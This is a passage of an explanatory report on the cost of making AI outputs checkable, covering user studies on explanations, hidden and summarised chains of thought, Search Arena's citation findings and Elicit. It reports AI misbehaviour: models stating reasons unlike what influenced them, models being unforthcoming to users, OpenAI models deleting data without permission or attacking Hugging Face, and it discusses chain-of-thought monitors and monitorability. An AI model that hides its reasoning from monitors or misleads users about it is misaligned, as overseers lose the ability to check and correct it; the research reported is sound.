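The lemonade game put a price on an explanation, but participants didn't have to accept worse advice to get one. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) tested that trade-off directly in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*. They surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, and removed ten who failed checks for careless answers. Each person answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit risk or reoffending. Every question offered a choice between a readable rule and a black box (a model whose workings the user can't read), with the estimated accuracy of both.

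Losses in this survey are relative to the black box's accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as a 5% loss. About 80% of respondents accepted the rule when it lost up to 4%. At a 5% loss, roughly another 20% of them switched to the black box. At least 30% still chose the rule when it lost 25%. Some of these respondents may not have been paying attention, because a person who answers at random picks the rule half the time. Pan and colleagues conclude that people are strict about accuracy but differ widely, and that users should be able to choose for themselves.

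Their system allows this choice for each prediction, which can make the loss much smaller. In one example, they predicted delinquency from a survey of children's experiences. The first rule covered 83.7% of the children and was right 93.3% of the time, the same as the black box. The last rule covered 2.6% of them and was right 52.4% of the time, against 71.4% for the black box. Using the four rules throughout would lower accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, weighted by the share of children each rule covered. More than three-quarters of that loss comes from the last two rules, which covered fewer than one child in ten. A buyer could use readable rules for the easy cases and lose almost no accuracy.

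In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed 950 Mechanical Turk participants image-recognition models with one of four kinds of visual explanation, such as a heatmap. They then asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before the participant would use it instead.

| Level of risk | Example | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Recognising bird species for education | 6.2 points |
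| Medium | Recognising goods at an automatic checkout | 8.2 points |
| High | Interpreting the scene for a self-driving car | 10.9 points |

The question's wording may have raised these figures. Asking what would "convince" someone to give up explanations suggests that the answer should be higher than the explained model's accuracy. Participants also faced no penalty for demanding much higher accuracy.

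Participants were willing to give up several points of accuracy for explanations that had just failed to help them spot the model's mistakes. In one test, they saw four possible predictions for a photograph of a bird, each with a heatmap, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a separate test, they found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues told participants how well they had done before asking about accuracy.

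### Whether higher stakes make people want explanations

As the risk rose in the image experiment, participants asked for more accuracy in return for giving up explanations. Surveys of public attitudes suggest the opposite. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

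When accuracy wasn't in question, people said they wanted explanations, especially for important decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for the importance of explaining a decision was 5 for parole and 2 for organising pictures. People also cared more about explanations when a system allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers varied the system's stated accuracy between 60% and 90%.

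In two of the studies, participants then moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy. They favoured it more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though those were the decisions for which people most wanted explanations.

The lean was slight, with the average answer only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, based on the reported statistics. In the larger study, with 1,344 participants, higher stakes had an extremely small effect. The slider also can't be converted into accuracy points. Nobody would use a parole system that was "not at all accurate", so a person who chose the middle probably meant that both qualities mattered, not that a half-accurate system would do. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition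 of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important.

Two British citizens' juries faced a more realistic choice in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, a cross-section of the public hears evidence on a question and discusses it before voting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, helped commission the juries so that it could write guidance on explaining AI decisions, according to its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). The juries met in Manchester and Coventry and had 18 members each. Jurors received £500 for five days and heard experts argue for accuracy and for explanations.

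*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the combined votes of participants who considered four uses of AI and three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate, and a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was 85% accurate and showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

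| Use | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial | C: 95%, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest they cared about what a person could do with the explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to improve the next application, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias. By contrast, one juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you've won but not the order in which the balls came up. The size of the stakes doesn't explain these votes, because being prosecuted is serious too.

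Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, when they asked consumers to choose between explanations of targeted adverts and loan decisions. Consumers generally disliked counterfactual explanations (explanations of what would have changed the result), but disliked them less after a refusal. A refused borrower can act on such an explanation, which supports the Court of Justice's suggestion that credit agencies provide one.

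The jury results call for caution. Only 36 people took part, and the two groups disagreed about hiring. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke survivors. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal-justice experts, but not from people whom the system might reject. The jurors were also advising public bodies and companies on what to use, and did not have to pay for it themselves.

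The ICO held three discussions with data scientists, executives and compliance staff the following month. Its research identified cost and the pace of innovation among the obstacles to explainable AI. This research comes closer than the other experiments to showing what business buyers think, but it doesn't show whether any company bought or rejected a product because of its explanations.

### Setting these answers beside the 20-point gap

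The legible model in the prover-verifier experiment was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for its rival. That is a relative loss of 25%, equal to the largest loss in the survey by Pan and colleagues. At that loss, at least 30% of respondents would still have chosen the readable option. Taken at face value, this suggests that a developer could lose most of its customers by imposing such a large loss of accuracy on everyone, but might still find a minority who would accept it.

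However, the two scales are only loosely comparable. The survey used predictions with two possible outcomes, where a coin toss is right half the time. A 25% loss takes a model that is right 70% of the time down to 52.5%, which makes it hardly worth using. Guessing almost never solves a word problem, so a model with 60% accuracy is still very useful. People might therefore tolerate the loss more in mathematics.

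The benefit to users also differs. A readable rule only explains a prediction, while a legible solution to a word problem lets the reader find the wrong step, which should matter more to a buyer whose errors are expensive. The survey respondents may therefore have overvalued explanations, and their answers may be weak evidence of what they would give up for working they can check.

The juries' systems A and C were also 20 points apart, but going from 95% to 75% accuracy means five times as many errors, while going from 80% to 60% doubles them. The 15 jurors who chose A in the criminal-justice case therefore accepted a proportionally larger increase in errors than the buyer of the legible mathematics model would.

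The most serious gap in the evidence is that no customer in these experiments paid for a less accurate product because it was easier to check. The lemonade players had money at stake but gave up no accuracy. The survey respondents and jurors chose between accuracy and explanations, but their choices cost them nothing.

### Whether explanations improve decisions or trust

A buyer might reasonably pay for an explanation that led to better decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions with 300 Mechanical Turk participants. Each participant read 50 descriptions of people. Half judged whether defendants would reoffend, and half judged whether people had a high income. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with a rule that explained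 it, such as one combining age and prior convictions.

AI predictions helped people judge income, but adding explanations didn't help significantly more. In the reoffending task, neither predictions nor explanations made a significant difference. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes, but explanations didn't improve it. Of the 200 people who saw AI predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those saw no explanations. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

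The explanation gave people no way to verify the advice, as in most of the comparisons that Fok and Weld reviewed. Explanations might still have commercial value if they made people trust a good system enough to use it. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with a simpler way to earn trust, showing people how often the system turns out to be right.

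Their 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Someone who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 80% and changed to 60% had moved half the distance and scored 0.5. Some participants also saw which information affected the model's estimates, in general or for that couple, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

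Explanations did not robustly increase trust. Learning the outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect, although it improved people's estimates only modestly. This was partly because some people overreacted to the outcomes, going further than the AI recommended or moving in the opposite direction after its advice had turned out badly. These results suggest that explanations are a less dependable way for a vendor to win customers than they seemed in the lemonade game, and that a product with a visible record of success may not need them at all.

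### Citations that don't support the answer

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people prefer language-model answers whose linked web pages support their claims. On a public website, users asked their own questions, received answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations with 13 models and more than 12,000 votes.

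They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. The model gives each feature of an answer a coefficient, which is positive if answers with more of that feature tended to win. Longer answers tended to win (0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209).

The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split the answers into separate claims and compare each claim with the web page it cited. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.273, which is 96% as large. On the usual reading of these coefficients, one more unit of either kind would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%.

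Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Monday, and an answer says yes with a link to the museum's history page. The link is irrelevant, but a user who doesn't open it sees the same citation mark as if it led to the opening hours. The votes are consistent with many users judging answers by the mark.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Answers with many citations may also be better written or researched, and users may have voted for those qualities. The language model that judged the citations will have made some mistakes. Users also rewarded more than the number of citations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally won more votes even though they tended to filter out irrelevant pages and cite fewer sources. Still, a developer that trained a model on votes like these would reward irrelevant citations almost as much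 as supporting ones, unless it checked the citations separately.

### How the appearance of support can win customers

The break-even formula shows why this matters for the legibility tax. A buyer's value per answer depends on d, the share of wrong answers that checking catches. But buyers decide what to purchase using the catch rate they expect, which may be wrong. If they expect a rate b, they overvalue each answer by

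(1 − a)(b − d)L,

where a is the model's accuracy and L is the loss from an uncaught error. A vendor can raise b by adding links or a confident explanation, whether or not d changes.

Suppose L = 10V and rival vendors sell the two models from the break-even example. The more accurate model comes with citations that look helpful but aren't, so buyers expect to catch 90% of its errors but catch only 30%. As before, the catch rates are invented and the values leave out the cost of checking.

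| Product | Accuracy | Catch rate expected | Actual catch rate | Value expected | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible model | 60% | 90% | 90% | 0.2V | 0.2V |
| More accurate model with poor citations | 80% | 90% | 30% | 0.6V | −0.6V |

The buyer chooses the second product but would have been better off with neither. The legible model's vendor took on the burden of making its answers easier to check and lost the sale, even though the buyer had good reason to want checkable answers. The vendor could advertise that its answers are easier to check, but its rival can make the same claim.

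Buyers could find out by testing the citations, but this takes time. Say 30% of one product's citations don't support the text, compared with 5% of another's. A buyer who opens two links from each has a 51% chance of seeing a bad citation from the worse product and about a 10% chance of seeing one from the better product, so nearly half of such buyers would find nothing wrong with the worse one. With 20 links from each, they would expect to find six bad citations from the worse product and one from the better, which is a fairly clear difference. But checking all 40 links at three minutes each takes two hours. A company choosing a tool for 500 employees should be willing to spend that long, but someone choosing a chatbot for personal use probably won't.

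This is less of a problem when errors show up quickly. A lemonade seller learns by evening whether the advice was good, and the speed-dating experiment suggests that people respond to such results more than to explanations. But a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have done so. A doctor may not be able to tell whether a patient got worse because of bad advice or despite good advice. In these settings customers need checkable answers more, but also find it harder to tell whether a product provides them.

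Someone else can do the checking, as opposing lawyers do when they look for invented cases. Independent tests, like those of legal research tools, can also spread the cost of checking across many buyers. Such a test would reward checkability only if it measured how many wrong answers users catch with each product, because a count of links or a survey of users' confidence would favour the vendor with the poor citations.

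## Language-model products that show or hide their reasoning

The market for reasoning models is one place to look for the demand that the experiments on users couldn't measure. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each company decides whether its customers can read it. Since 2024, companies have hidden the chain of thought, shown it and hidden it again, while some customers have asked to see more.

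### From o1 to Gemini 2.5

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and believed this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore couldn't train the chain of thought to follow company policy, and it didn't want customers to see text it hadn't trained in this way. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the full text.

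OpenAI admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI billed developers for reasoning tokens they weren't allowed to read. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies charge for text.)

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1 that displayed its whole chain of thought. Within three weeks OpenAI responded by changing its newest small model to show users more of its reasoning, as Jackson (2025) reported on 7 February in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) connects the change to pressure from R1, and adds that the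 earlier overview of the model's reasoning had made it hard for developers to understand its logic and adjust their prompts.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1, but faces backlash*, OpenAI said it made the change because users had told it that understanding the model's reasoning supported better-informed decisions and helped build trust. But the company still hid the original text because that text was "hard to understand", and displayed a tidied version instead. Some users objected almost at once.

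This is the clearest case of a competitor's openness changing what a leading company showed its customers. But it doesn't clearly show demand for visible reasoning, because R1 was also free to download and cheap to use. OpenAI changed only the display, so the change didn't reduce accuracy.

Google moved in the opposite direction in May 2025, when it replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes the full reasoning as one of the model's main advantages over OpenAI's products. Developers used it to debug their software. For example, if Gemini was instructed to ignore cancelled orders and its total was too high, the developer could read the reasoning to see whether the model had missed the instruction or added wrongly.

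The change provoked a long thread on Google's developer forum, titled *Massive Regression*. One user who relied on the text to check that Gemini was following instructions said they had cancelled their subscription and urged others to do the same. The post received 40 likes. If its author and everyone who liked it had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, Google would have lost just under $10,000 a year. A forum is a poor measure of sales, and business customers may have complained in private, but there is no public sign that the decision cost Google much.

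Google's staff accepted that developers had a good reason to want the reasoning text. In *Massive Regression*, one of them wrote that it might eventually become a "critical requirement of all AI systems", as models do more of their work while reasoning. In the short term, staff offered better summaries and, in another reply in *Massive Regression*, early notice of future changes. Google had added "thought signatures", which let Gemini pick up its earlier reasoning later in a conversation, as some developers needed. These are encrypted copies of the reasoning that a program can send back to the model, but people can't read them to check the reasoning.

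Customers who want the full reasoning text can still get it from some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the model Beam with the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM-5.3-Flash exposes its whole chain of thought. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper and give users more control, so even strong demand for them wouldn't show how much customers value visible reasoning.

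### Why rivals want the text

TechTalks reports that OpenAI hid the chain of thought to stop rivals from training on it. In this kind of training, called distillation, a company sends thousands of problems to a rival's model, saves the reasoning and the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The reasoning is more useful for training than the answers because it contains the steps.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports separately testing two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter open model. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their total is the usual measure of its size.) Reinforcement learning alone brought the model's score on a mathematics competition for school students to 47.0%, while training on text written by R1 brought it to 72.6% with far less computing. A competitor who could collect such text from o1 would have saved a great deal of money.

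Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it because its model is better than its rivals' models. If publishing the chain of thought lets rivals catch up one month sooner each year, the company loses about $167 million. Visible reasoning would have to increase its sales by about 1.7% to make up for this, before any extra running costs. These figures are invented, but they show why even a fairly popular feature might not be worth offering.

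DeepSeek had much less to lose by showing R1's reasoning. It had already released the model for anyone to run, under a licence that allowed others to train on its output, so hiding the reasoning on its own website would have protected very little. Companies with the most advanced closed models have the strongest incentive to hide their models' reasoning, and that incentive has probably grown. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that the American government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models, including their chains of thought.

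### What a summary can leave out

A summary of the model's reasoning protects the company by leaving out detail that a rival would want to copy, but a customer may need that detail to find a mistake.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the price before tax of an item that costs €150 including 20% sales tax. The right answer is €125, because adding 20% to €125 gives €150. A model that wrongly takes 20% off the total gets €120. Its chain of thought might contain the line "150 × 0.8 = 120", where a reader who knows the rule can see the error. The summary might be "Removed the 20% tax from the total to find the net price." It is easier to read and seems reasonable, but it doesn't help the shopkeeper catch the mistake. In the terms Emmons and colleagues use, the summary is legible but lacks coverage.

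A summary may also misdescribe the reasoning. One developer in *Massive Regression* claimed that the summaries of Gemini's reasoning were often plain wrong because the model that wrote them had misinterpreted the text. That is one person's impression, but customers who see only the summary cannot test it.

Even the full chain of thought may not be faithful, since a model can reach an answer partly through internal calculations that it never writes down. An accurate summary of an unfaithful chain of thought would still give the customer the wrong reasons.

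Kim and Lee penalised their translator for defending wrong answers persuasively, whereas OpenAI has described o3-mini's reasoning display as a way to help people understand how the model thinks. The display may still please customers, much as explanations made dermatologists more confident without clearly improving their diagnoses.

### The monitorability tax

Companies that hide the chain of thought from customers still read it themselves, usually with a second model called a monitor. OpenAI published a large study of this practice by Guan and colleagues in December 2025. A model is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can predict facts about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. This differs from legibility as used elsewhere in the debate about checkable answers, because a monitor may detect that a model cheated without establishing whether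 the answer is correct.

The researchers built 13 evaluations with known facts for the monitor to find. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it detects by the share of negative cases it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

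In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor. Larger models pose a problem because they do more calculation per token, so more of their reasoning can take place inside the network without being written out. OpenAI therefore trained a family of models in which the most heavily trained used about 100 times as much computing in initial training as the least. It then let each model reason for different lengths of time and compared how monitorable the models were at the same level of ability.

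A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of switching from the large model to the small one. The invented figures below show them separately. The compute used is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens written | Computing | Accuracy | Misbehaviour caught |
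|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Small, long reasoning | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Large, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 2 | 73% | 60% |

A company that replaces the large model that reasons briefly with the small one pays twice as much for the same accuracy, a tax of 100%. For the same money, it could run the large model for longer and get three points more accuracy than the small model gives. OpenAI doesn't give a single percentage for the extra computing, which depends on the pair of models and the level of ability.

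The study has important limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably less regular than the others. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which the models had been trained on. OpenAI also left out waiting time, although a customer may not want to wait for ten times as many tokens, even if the small model generates each one faster.

Asking follow-up questions may be a cheaper way to get some of the benefit. When the researchers asked a model, for example, whether it had used the hint, its new chain of thought often contained facts missing from the first one. A company could do this only for answers that look suspicious, instead of paying extra for all of them. Monitors improved less when they saw the model's reply to the follow-up question but not its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to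 the user, so a customer may not be able to learn the same things just by asking.

### A less monitorable flagship

In late 2025 the outlook for monitoring was fairly good. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found several leading models highly monitorable, and OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning at current scales didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. But on 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

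OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial" and attributes most of it to shorter, less informative chains of thought. Astra seems to need to write down less of its reasoning. Most, but not all, of the difference disappears when it writes at length. On some health questions, the patient's opinion appeared to influence Astra's answer, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion.

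Customers may not have noticed any of this. In the same tests, Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, and in some cases the answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. Customers who never see the full chain of thought have little reason to complain when it becomes less informative. OpenAI hid that text in 2024, which removed the most direct way for customers to notice such a decline and take their business elsewhere.

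Kahn also reports that OpenAI used a method called "looping" in part of Astra. A looped model sends its internal result through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything, whereas an ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once and writes down the result before continuing. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If a developer had to give up savings that large to keep reasoning readable, its product would cost two to ten times as much to run, a tax of 100% to 900% in Leike's terms.

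OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole decrease to looping, or to apply the 50% to 90% saving to Astra.

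Still, the commercial pressures Kahn describes all favour less readable reasoning. Business customers have been complaining about the price of advanced models, which gives developers a reason to choose designs that use less computing. Reasoning that stays inside the network is also harder for rivals to copy.

The strongest objections came from AI safety specialists, who were not speaking as customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, worried that competitors would take the method further and called for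 an industry-wide standard.

OpenAI has its own reasons to care about monitoring its models' reasoning. Several of its researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but fragile, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The company now monitors every task in which outside customers let Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It justified Astra's release by citing the model's better behaviour in tests. It also promised not to accept further declines in its ability to monitor models beyond an unspecified limit, unless it finds new ways to show that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

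A customer could also have a financial reason to care. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. Suppose a task costs $1, or $2 with the more monitorable model from the table, which lets a monitor catch 85% of such incidents in time instead of 50%. The extra dollar is worth paying if an incident costs more than about $4,500. Many businesses would lose more than that if a model deleted the wrong database, but keeping a backup or requiring the model to ask for permission may well be cheaper. The true rate of incidents may also be higher than 0.063%, which counts only those that OpenAI's monitor detected.

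The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* notes that some regulatory regimes make it critical to be able to observe how a model behaves. But the European rules on high-risk systems require logs, instructions and human oversight, and a provider could probably supply all three without a readable chain of thought. No customer or regulator is publicly known to have penalised OpenAI for the decrease.

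### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, is the first law in the United States to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026) explains that the act broadly follows earlier laws in California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

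The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company examines its internal controls and checks whether it has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and reports.

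If a model recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine without showing any reasoning that a doctor could check, the auditor would examine whether the company had published its framework, carried out the risk assessments and reported the results. The audit would not cover whether anyone could have checked the dose. The Act does require companies to publish some summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", but these concern catastrophic risk.

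The law could affect chains of thought indirectly. A framework must cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around oversight. If a developer committed in its framework to withholding any model below a certain monitorability score, and then released one, the auditor could report a breach. OpenAI's limit on further losses could become such a commitment if the company specified a number. But each developer writes its own framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

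According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law gives customers no right to sue, so they can't use it to demand more. It gives companies more reason to keep their published safety promises, but it doesn't require them to promise readable reasoning.

### Ought and Elicit: selling the steps

Some companies have bet that customers will pay for systems whose work they can follow. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, made the case for such systems in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should build AI systems from steps that people understand, and supervise each step, instead of training a whole system on its final results.

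Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument was partly commercial. Training on results works only where somebody can measure the results, and for many valuable questions that takes too long. A government that wants to know how a policy will affect the country in 30 years can't wait to find out which predictions were right, but it can judge whether the evidence and each step of the argument are sound. They also warned that a system trained on results may learn to produce whatever scores well, which becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable.

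Ought's product, Elicit, applied this idea to scientific literature. If a researcher asks whether creatine improves memory, Elicit searches for studies, selects the relevant ones and fills in a table with the dose, number of participants and result of each. The researcher can open an entry to see the passage it came from. If the summary seems too optimistic, they can check whether the search missed a study or the software extracted the wrong information from one.

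Early evidence suggested that supervising a model's reasoning steps might improve accuracy rather than reduce it. OpenAI researchers tested this on competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one grader on whether each step was right and another only on whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose the best of many attempted solutions. The first grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the second for 72.4%. Training the first grader required people to label about 800,000 steps.

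The leading reasoning models were then trained mainly on outcomes. DeepSeek reported that it had tried to reward individual steps while developing R1, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It mainly rewarded correct final answers instead. R1's chain of thought was visible even though DeepSeek hadn't supervised the process in Ought's sense. In 2025 OpenAI also began selling Deep Research, which it had trained to carry out whole research tasks and write long reports with citations. Elicit's customers could now get linked sources from a product trained on outcomes rather than process.

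Elicit has nevertheless survived as a business. It became a separate company in 2023 with $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in February 2025. It has claimed more than two million users, including people on the free version. This shows some demand for research software that people can check, but customers may be paying mainly for the time it saves. No published test seems to compare Elicit's accuracy with that of an otherwise similar system trained only on results, so the size of any legibility tax is unknown.

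### Guide Labs: an interpretable language model

Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, went further and changed the model itself. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter language model that, according to the company, can trace every token it writes to parts of the user's text, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. A customer could also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Y Combinator's *Guide Labs*, a launch notice from the start-up investor that backed the company, makes the commercial case that experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery need to know why a model gave an answer.

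Guide Labs' claims about performance are encouraging but hard to interpret. The company trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says the results are "within range of" those of models trained on two to seven times more data, or roughly 2.7 to 9.5 trillion tokens. According to PoweredbyAI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM*, it also claims 90% of the capability of existing models. The missing 10% could be due to the smaller amount of data, in which case more training could remove it, or it could be capability lost in exchange for interpretability. To find out, Guide Labs would have to train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data and publish the comparison.

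Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) challenges the assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. It reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company trained models with up to about a thousand times more computing power. This is encouraging for the method, but interpretable models could still be less capable than ordinary ones. For example, if interpretable models improved from 50% to 70% accuracy while ordinary ones improved from 55% to 75%, the gap would still be five points.

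Suppose the 90% figure is right and a customer must choose between an ordinary model with 80% accuracy and an interpretable one with 72%. As in the earlier break-even example, customers catch 30% of the ordinary model's errors. If the traces help them catch 90% of the interpretable model's errors, the interpretable model is the better choice once an uncaught error costs more than about 0.7 times the value of a correct answer. If the traces don't help and customers still catch only 30%, the interpretable model is worse no matter how much an uncaught error costs.

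The traces may not help customers check answers. For a recommended dose, they might show that the model relied on the concepts "kidney function" and "body weight" and on a particular group of medical texts. An engineer could use this to find out why the model makes a certain kind of mistake, but a doctor would still have to work out whether the dose was right. Guide Labs is therefore mainly offering faithful explanations of how the model reached its answer, and a customer who wants to check that answer may get more from a link to the dosing guidelines.

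There is little evidence yet about what customers will pay. Guide Labs had raised $9 million, according to Chowdhry (2025). When it launched Steerling-8B, it still planned to build a larger model and begin selling access to it, according to PoweredbyAI. The funding shows only that investors expected a market.

Lending looks like the most promising part of that market, because American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. But for ordinary credit files, restricted scoring models already meet that need with little loss of accuracy. Guide Labs would need to find lenders that want a language model to make the decision itself, perhaps because the decision depends on business plans or other documents that a scorecard can't process.

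## Machine-checked proofs: paying for answers a computer can verify

Elicit's customers can open the passage behind each entry in a table, but they still have to read it. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer can do the checking if the model writes its proof in a formal language, with rules strict enough for a program to apply. In terms of the break-even condition, checking then costs the customer almost nothing and catches nearly every error. But formal proofs are much harder to write than ordinary ones.

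### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. AI developers mostly use one called Lean, though *LeanSide* (2026) lists Isabelle and Rocq as alternatives. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, both written as code. This one proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
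    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if a and b are each twice some whole number, then so is a + b. The rest is the proof. The "obtain" lines name the halves of a and b as k and m, and the last line gives k + m as half of a + b. A built-in tool called omega does the remaining arithmetic.

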